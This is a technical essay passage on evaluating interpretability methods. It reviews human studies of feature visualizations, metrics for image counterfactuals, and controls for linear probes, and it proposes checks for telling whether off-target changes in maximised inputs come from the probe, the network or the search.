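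If synthetic images isolate what a unit responds to, people who study them should be good at predicting the unit's activations. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic images with a simple alternative, photographs that strongly activate the unit. Participants studied one kind of image and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the unit strongly. The units were feature maps from many layers of Inception-V1.

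The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing photographs. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

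Part of this advantage may come from comparing photographs with photographs. But people usually want to know how a network handles ordinary inputs, so the test is fair for that purpose.

Another weakness of the test's format is that participants can apparently use the weakly activating images, which are also shown, to rule out the wrong answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which should have been almost useless. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, where guessing would give 50%.

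This makes it hard to accept the 82% and 92% figures as they stand. But it can't explain all of the photographs' advantage, because photographs still did better when participants saw a single strongly activating image and had no weakly activating images to use.

Photographs can also mislead, because they may show the feature that activates a unit alongside others that merely accompany it. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will be full of dogs' faces, while a synthetic image might show only eyes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this supposed advantage of synthetic images. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch over a different region, and chose which would activate the unit more. To answer correctly, they needed to know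 which part of the photograph mattered.

The study included 323 crowdworkers and two experts, with 50 crowdworkers in each condition of the main analysis. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images and between 66% and 67% with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. People who saw no reference images scored 60%, so synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did.

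These experiments used the 2017 method, and better pictures may help more. Görgün's group ran a similar test with 42 participants, four class units and nine units from inside a ResNet50. For the inner units, accuracy was 95% with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. The test did not include photographs, so it doesn't show whether VITAL's pictures help as much as photographs do.

People may also be poor judges of how well they understand a feature. Colin and colleagues showed 377 participants a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps for features from six vision transformers. Some participants described the feature and rated their confidence, while others clicked where they expected it in a new photograph. Confidence was highest for features from the model DINOv2, but people agreed least about what those features were. DINOv2's features also roughly tied with another model's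 as the hardest to locate, with scores within half a point of each other. Because participants saw synthetic images and photographs together, the study can't show which kind of image caused the misplaced confidence.

### Small changes to a real input

Concept backpropagation starts from a real input and penalises departures from it, so the results for images generated from noise may be too pessimistic for this method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) provides the closest test. Its method starts from a photograph, raises the activation of a chosen unit, and penalises changes in activations at an early layer rather than changes in pixels.

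The study repeated the check by Geirhos's group on 1,751 photographs from 50 classes, again with Inception-V1. Without a penalty, the activations drifted towards those of ordinary synthetic images. With a moderate penalty, the altered photographs resembled other photographs of their class more, on average, than those photographs resembled one another. A very strong penalty gave good results in early layers but worse results in later layers.

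This is encouraging, although a score better than a real photograph's may be a sign of exaggeration. Suppose a photograph's activations consist of a pattern shared by its class plus individual variation with three times the variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 1/4. If a search doubles the shared pattern in one of them, the correlation becomes

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{(4+3)(1+3)}}\approx0.38.$$

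The altered photograph now scores better than a real one because it is more extreme.

It also matters where the penalty is applied. For example, suppose two plain grey images have brightness 0.50 and 0.52, and a third has stripes that alternate between the two shades. Measured in pixels, the striped image is closer to each plain image than the plain images are to each other, but it is far from both in a network's early layers, because those layers detect edges. The study found that penalising pixel distance let faint patterns spread across the whole picture, whereas penalising distance in the early layer kept the changes near the relevant object.

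*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) studies methods for finding the important parts of an image. It similarly found that optimised changes to an image moved the network's activations further from their original values when the search did not constrain those activations.

Hammersborg and Strümke's penalties apply to inputs, so the good result for *Feature Accentuation* may not extend to their pictures. Some of their housing searches also made large changes to the input. The chess searches look safer because each changes a limited number of pieces and favours legal positions, but a legal position can still be very unlike those in the games the network learned from.

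The altered photographs also helped people only a little. About 300 participants predicted which of two image crops would activate a unit, for 50 units in Inception-V1. Accuracy was 58.4% with an altered photograph, 55.9% with the photograph that most activated the unit and 50.3% with no explanation. The study reports a statistically significant benefit, but the 2.5-point gap between the two kinds of photograph is smaller than the standard error of about 5 points listed for each. The test also favoured the altered photographs, because it used cases that the network represented differently from the unit's top photograph.

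### Using the pictures to explore

Geirhos and colleagues suggest using these pictures, alongside real examples, to explore a network and come up with ideas, but not to confirm those ideas. A picture can help with exploration even if the network processes it strangely, because a researcher can then check the idea with ordinary inputs.

In an example from *Feature Accentuation*, Inception-V1 classified a photograph of a barber's shop as a truck. Altering the photograph to raise the truck score turned a wrinkled curtain into something like the side of a truck, which suggested that the curtain had caused the mistake. Covering the curtain in the original photograph could test this.

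The same method can also suggest wrong ideas. When the researchers raised the score for "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the search added features of a school bus, although that class was among those the original photograph activated least. They therefore recommend combining the resulting picture with a map of where the original photograph already activated the feature. Similarly, if a chess search adds a rook to create a threat, the rook raises the probe's reading but doesn't show that the network already detected a threat in the original position.

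## Tests that tell apart the probe, the model and the search

When a rook appears in a maximised position, or a road appears beside a car, the picture alone can't show where it came from. Five checks can narrow down the source:

1. Recompute the concept function on the maximised input, to see whether the concept changed or only the probe's output.
2. Undo the off-target changes and run the probe again.
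3. Score the maximised input with another probe, trained on different data.
4. Repeat the search with random labels, an untrained network and a probe on the raw input.
5. Change the network's activations and see whether its output follows.

Researchers already use random labels, untrained networks and raw inputs as controls when judging a probe's accuracy, and many edit activations. Some who study image counterfactuals also score the altered images with a second model. The remaining steps in the sequence are proposals: recomputing the concept, undoing the changes, and applying the usual controls to the maximised input instead of to the probe's accuracy.

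### Recomputing the concept

If code can compute the concept, it is easy to check whether the search produced it. If the computed value and the probe's output both rise, the search has created the concept, though something else may also have raised the output. If only the output rises, the probe no longer tracks the concept on this input, and the picture shows something other than the concept.

To estimate how much things other than the concept contributed to the probe's output on a maximised input, a researcher can compare that output with the probe's usual output on ordinary inputs that have the same concept value. For a yes-or-no concept, comparing the weighted sums before the sigmoid is better, because the sigmoid squeezes all high values close to 1. If ordinary positions with a threatened queen give a weighted sum of about 3 and a maximised position gives 9, the maximised position must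 contain something besides an ordinary threat.

This check would also show whose queen the search threatened in the chess experiment, a point on which the paper's text and figure caption differ. Hammersborg and Strümke's later work on full-size chess has a separate function for each threat, and a researcher could run both on every maximised position.

Photographs usually need human labels, and the labellers shouldn't know which concept the search targeted. The most common measure for image counterfactuals is the flip rate, which *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of altered images that change the classifier's prediction. It can't replace human labels, because applied to a probe it would measure only whether the probe's output changed.

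### Undoing the extra changes

As with the extra chess pieces, a researcher can restore one off-target feature and run the probe again. If the output falls a lot, the probe or the layer is responsible for the change. If it stays the same, the search or the image prior probably added the feature.

Undoing features one at a time can miss a large combined effect. In the earlier example, the 784 unrelated inputs together produced 89% of the rise in the output, but undoing any one of them would remove only about 0.1% of that rise. Interactions between features cause a similar problem. Suppose the probe responds when either of two knights is missing, and the search has removed both. Putting back just one knight doesn't change the probe's output, so each removal looks irrelevant.

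A researcher should therefore also undo all the off-target changes together, and apply each one alone to the original input. Testing every combination of *k* changes takes 2^*k* runs of the network, which is only 64 runs for six changes. Undoing changes can create artefacts, such as an illegal chess position or a visible seam in a photograph, and the probe may respond to those. For small boards, the exhaustive check of one- and two-piece edits does not depend on which changes the search found.

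### Counting unrelated changes in images

A photograph has no list of pieces to put back, so research on counterfactuals uses attribute detectors instead. One measure is the mean number of attributes changed, or MNAC. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) defines it, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$\mathrm{MNAC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{1}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(O_a(x_i')>\beta\big)\neq\mathbb{1}\big(O_a(x_i)>\beta\big)\Big].$$

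Here *x*ᵢ is an original image, *x*ᵢ′ is the altered version, and *O*ₐ is the detector's score for attribute *a*. An attribute counts as present if its score exceeds β. The formula counts the attributes that appeared or disappeared in each image and averages over the *N* images. If the list *A* includes the target, an edit that changes only the target scores 1, so the off-target count leaves the target out of the sum.

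Another measure, correlation difference or CD, is harder to pin down. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes it as the average number of non-target attributes altered by accident. Guo and colleagues describe it as a check on whether the changes stay consistent with correlations in the training data. These are different things. A measure that fits the second description could be written as

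$$\sum_a\left|r'_{qa}-r_{qa}\right|,$$

where *r*_qa is the correlation between the target *q* and attribute *a* in the dataset, and *r*′_qa is the correlation between their changes across the altered images.

Suppose beards and neckties have a correlation of 0.5 in the dataset. The pair would contribute 0 to this sum if the edits changed beards and neckties with the same correlation, but 0.5 if neckties changed independently of beards, even though the independent edits isolate the beard better. A correlation-adjusted measure is therefore a poor test of whether a probe has isolated its concept. It is still useful alongside MNAC, because many changed attributes with a small correlation difference would suggest that the changes follow correlations in the dataset.

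Both measures include the detector's own mistakes. *DifCluE* (2025) reports a detector for the 40 CelebA attributes that found 81% of people with blond hair and 97% of those smiling. If each of 39 unrelated attributes had a 2% chance of flipping by mistake, MNAC would average 0.78 changes per image even if nothing had changed. Running the images through the autoencoder or diffusion model without a search would give a baseline for these errors.

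A threshold also hides gradual changes, such as a slightly older face. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead scores how much each labelled attribute changed, and suggests using the attribute's range in a background dataset to set the scale. This scaling would also suit the housing data, where a change of nine rooms is hard to interpret without knowing how much the number of rooms normally varies.

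Many studies also report pixel distances. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a new method had lower distances on CelebA than its baseline on all three measures (0.0156 against 0.0227, 0.0267 against 0.0319, and 0.0389 against 0.0428). These reductions of 9% to 31% don't show which attributes changed. Adding a small necktie might change fewer pixels than brightening the whole photograph.

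The search itself can scatter changes across an image. Guo and colleagues compared several ways of limiting where a diffusion model may edit a face. The changes spread over the image when they limited edits according to pixel differences, but concentrated around the mouth when they used the classifier's gradient to choose the region again at each step. Their method for smiles starts from the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients, which prevents most other changes. A concentrated edit made this way therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores the rest of the face.

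### Scoring the result with a second probe

If the maximised input scores highly only because of something peculiar to one probe, a probe trained on other examples should give it a much lower score. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) uses a version of this check for networks that predict a number from an image. A second network with the same architecture, called the oracle, also scores each altered image, and the study averages the absolute difference between the two networks' predictions. It treats a small difference as a sign that the change doesn't depend on one particular model.

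Agreement between two probes is weaker evidence than disagreement. In the earlier two-feature example, a ridge probe with a penalty of 1 responds half as much to the unrelated feature *n* as to the concept *c*. The search with this probe raises *c* by 2 and *n* by 1. If the probe is scaled so that one unit of *c* adds 1 to its output, the output rises by 2.5. The output of an unpenalised probe, which measures *c* exactly, rises by 2, and the difference of 0.5 comes from *n*. But the output of a new probe trained with the same penalty on fresh examples would also rise by 2.5. This agreement could be mistaken for confirmation, although both probes wrongly respond to *n*.

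The second probe should differ from the first in how much it relies on the suspected feature. For cars and roads, a balanced probe would be trained on photographs in which roads are equally common with and without cars. The false-positive probe of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues was trained without any cars, so it would respond to the surroundings instead. If a picture made to maximise "car" scores highly on this car-free probe and poorly on the balanced one, most of its score on the original probe probably comes from the surroundings.

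A low score on the balanced probe can also be misleading. That probe may be inaccurate, or the maximised input may differ so much from ordinary photographs that neither probe's score is reliable. It helps to test both probes on ordinary photographs first, including cars away from roads and roads without cars.

### What random labels can rule out

McGrath and colleagues trained their AlphaZero probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0. The random-label control scored zero at every layer and every stage of training. The raw input and the untrained network also scored low for many concepts, and scores often stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps. This is good evidence that training made those concepts easier to decode.

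The random-label control can't show whether a probe is too flexible. If each position gets its own random label, the labels of the test positions have no relation to the training set, so any probe, however flexible, should score close to zero. The control can still reveal a mistake in the procedure, such as the same position appearing in both the training and test sets.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a harder control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences by memorising which word has which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

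| Probe | Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | First | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural probe with 1,000 hidden units was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it was much better at memorising random ones. The probe on the untrained layer was nearly as accurate on the real tags as the probe on the second layer, but selectivity suggests that it relied more on recognising individual words. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this difference and make training seem to have added almost nothing.

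*Probing via Prompting* (2022) later questioned the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task with random tags. Each random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the model's activations may already contain. The paper tested a method that reads linguistic information through prompts, and found that it predicted random tags with 74.48% accuracy. This would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another experiment in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

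For example, suppose a researcher assigns a random label to each of the 36 squares on the small chess board, then gives each position the label of the square where the opponent's queen stands. The raw input already marks the queen's square, so a linear probe can give each square the right weight and score 100%. A queen-threat probe with 95% accuracy would then have a selectivity of −5 points. This negative score would not show a flaw in the threat probe, because the control task is easy for this input.

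High selectivity can also mislead, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as a sign that the layer encodes the target property. A car probe that relies on roads could easily have high selectivity, because random labels break the link with roads as well as the link with cars.

A better control for that problem preserves the suspected correlation but removes any other link between the states and their labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The study trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. It measured performance with AUROC, the chance that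 a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat their controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

In the threatened-queen example, a researcher could shuffle the labels among positions with the same number of pieces. The control probe could still learn that threats are more common on emptier boards, but it couldn't learn anything about the queen's attackers. If maximising the control probe also removes distant pieces, their removal in the original experiment probably has little to do with the threat.

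### Using the controls on maximised inputs

A probe trained on random labels can show which changes the network and search tend to make for any target. But with random labels, the queen probe's L1 penalty would probably set every weight to zero, leaving the search no direction to follow. A probe with random weights of a suitable size is a simple substitute.

For random weights, the average result is easy to calculate. Let **j**ᵢ be the change in the layer's activations for a unit increase in input *i*. If the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

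$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{j}_i)^2\big]=\|\mathbf{j}_i\|^2.$$

An input that strongly affects the activations will tend to change a lot in a search for any concept. An off-target change is evidence about a particular concept only if it is clearly larger than this baseline.

An untrained network should have its own probe, because weights fitted to the trained network have no meaning in the untrained one. If the same off-target change appears, training isn't needed to produce it. If the change disappears, learning is a more likely cause, but the new probe also has different weights and may have failed in another way.

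Training a probe on the raw input removes the network from the test. If maximising this probe produces the same change, correlations in the data are enough to explain it. A different result doesn't prove that the network is responsible, since a linear probe on the input may be unable to compute the concept.

For concepts with continuous values, researchers also need a suitable measure of accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets, repeats this control 10 times and calculates

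$$1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than the control scores 0. Before anyone interprets a probe's maximised inputs, the score shows how much of the target the probe can decode.

### Changing the activations

Testing whether the network uses the concept requires editing its activations, which none of the checks so far does. In chess, a good first test uses a position where capturing the queen is the best move. If the network uses the concept, lowering the activations along the threat direction should reduce the network's probability for the capture. Raising them in a position without a threat is less informative, because no legal move captures the queen.

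If the capture becomes much less likely, the network uses something along that direction. That something may not be the threat alone, since the step can also change a feature that the layer mixes with it. If the capture stays about as likely, the network may not use the concept, or the probe may have found a direction that later layers ignore, as the unpenalised birth-year probe did. It helps to compare the result with steps of the same length in random directions, especially because a large step can disrupt the output simply by producing activations that never occur in real games.

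### Tracing what feeds a probe

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) study probes using real prompts instead of maximised inputs. They use a cross-layer transcoder, an additional model that rewrites part of a language model's calculations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trace how these features contribute to the probe's score for a prompt, producing a graph of the features that raised or lowered the score.

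The group made a second graph for the model's next token and compared it with the probe's graph. They removed features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. Each cell below shows the average probe score, followed by the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

| Model and probe | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
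|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28; 0% | 101.82; 100% | 36.50; 38% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84; 25% | 41.84; 100% | 2.93; 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10; 0% | 0.43; 100% | 0.67; 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11; 0% | 0.09; 100% | 0.08; 17% |

The toxicity results show that the graphs find features that matter to the probe. Palit and colleagues go further and conclude that representing a concept and producing a token rely on separate mechanisms. This is hard to accept in full because, in Gemma, removing the shared features lowered both scores more than removing the probe-only features did, and often changed the token too. The probe-only group also excludes, by definition, the features that the other graph linked to the token, which partly explains its small effect on the token. For truthfulness in Llama, the probe-only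 features had almost no effect on the score.

The identity of the features is more useful for finding off-target dependence. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but responded almost equally to positive and negative prompts. An important truthfulness feature responded to names of cities and countries, probably because many false statements in the dataset put a city in the wrong country. A reasoning feature responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual". These features resemble the road in a car probe, and the group found them without the distortions that a search can introduce.

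Tracing has its own sources of error. The transcoder can merge or miss features, as Palit and colleagues acknowledge, and people must infer what each feature means from examples. The group also made the four probe directions nearly perpendicular, so the graphs describe the adjusted directions and not necessarily the original probes.

For AlphaZero, a coarse version of tracing would not need a transcoder. Each main layer adds its result to the previous activations, so the probe's weighted sum at layer *d* splits exactly into contributions:

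$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_d=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_1+\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\mathbf{w}\cdot f_k(\mathbf{z}_k).$$

Here *f*ₖ(**z**ₖ) is what the next layer adds to the activations **z**ₖ. Calculating these terms before and after removing a distant knight would show where in the network the knight starts to affect the probe. It wouldn't show why, but a researcher would have much less of the network to examine.

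### A housing sample whose room count rose

In the first housing sample, the search raised rooms by 8.999 and bedrooms by 1.560 and lowered occupants by 0.223. This sample is a good case for the full sequence of tests. Hammersborg and Strümke don't report these tests, so the results below are predictions and possible outcomes.

Recomputing the concept requires the original values and units. If the changes are in original units, and the households started with one bedroom and three occupants on average, the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.92, so the search raised the concept substantially. Even then, the extra rooms could account for most of the rise in the probe's output.

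A rough calculation suggests that the change in the number of rooms produced about 97% of the rise in the probe's output. This assumes that the path was roughly linear, so that each feature's contribution was proportional to its squared change. If so, resetting the number of rooms to its original value should remove nearly all of the rise, while resetting bedrooms and occupants should hardly affect it. If the output stays high without the extra rooms, the linear approximation is wrong or the search changed the number of rooms unnecessarily. With only six features, all 64 combinations of reset and changed features are easy to test.

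If the output does fall, training a second probe on homes where the number of rooms and the ratio are uncorrelated would help show whether the first probe or the layer is responsible. If the second probe's search doesn't change the number of rooms and the probe still predicts the ratio well, the first probe depended on rooms unnecessarily. If its search also increases the number of rooms, the layer is the most likely cause.

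A more direct test of the layer is to raise rooms slightly and record the change in the activations, **r**, then do the same for bedrooms to get **b**. If **r** and **b** point in exactly the same direction, no linear probe on this layer can respond to bedrooms without also responding to rooms, at least near this sample. If their directions differ, some probe can respond to bedrooms but not to rooms, though it needs larger weights when the angle between them is small. At 5 degrees, the weights must be about 11 times as large as at 90 degrees, and a penalty on large weights may rule that out.

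This local test could give different results for different homes, since the search changed rooms much more in some samples than in others. The same probe also has to work for every sample, but weights that separate rooms from bedrooms near one home may not separate them near another.

The controls would show how specific the result is. If random weights also change rooms about six times as much as bedrooms, the network is simply more sensitive to rooms in these units. A linear probe on the raw features may also raise rooms, but that couldn't explain the large differences between samples.

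Finally, a researcher could increase the number of bedrooms by hand, keep the number of rooms fixed and record the change in the predicted house value. If the probe's direction represents the ratio of bedrooms to rooms, a step along it should have a similar effect. An effect closer to that of adding rooms would suggest that the direction mostly represents home size.

### From outcomes to sources

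The table covers the usual patterns, and a real case may match more than one row. The balanced probe in the third column is trained so that the suspected feature doesn't predict the concept. The table leaves out editing the activations because that tests whether the network uses the direction, not where an off-target change came from.

| Concept function | Undoing the off-target changes, alone and together | Balanced probe | Other evidence | Most likely source |
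|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Probe's output hardly falls | Responds to the concept | The extra changes vary with the starting point, step size or distance penalty | Search |
| Rises | Probe's output hardly falls | Responds to the concept | The same extra changes appear with unrelated probes and the same decoder | Image prior or decoder |
| Rises or stays the same | Probe's output falls | Ignores the extra feature | Its own search leaves the feature alone | Original probe's examples or fitting method |
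| Rises | Probe's output falls | Responds to the extra feature | The feature and the concept move the activations in nearly the same direction, but not in an untrained network | What the network has learned |
| Rises | Probe's output falls | Responds to the extra feature | The same change appears with an untrained network or a probe on the raw input | Input data or network architecture |
| Stays the same | Probe's output falls only when many changes are undone together | Gives a low score | The weighted sum is far above its range for ordinary inputs | Original probe's behaviour on unusual inputs |
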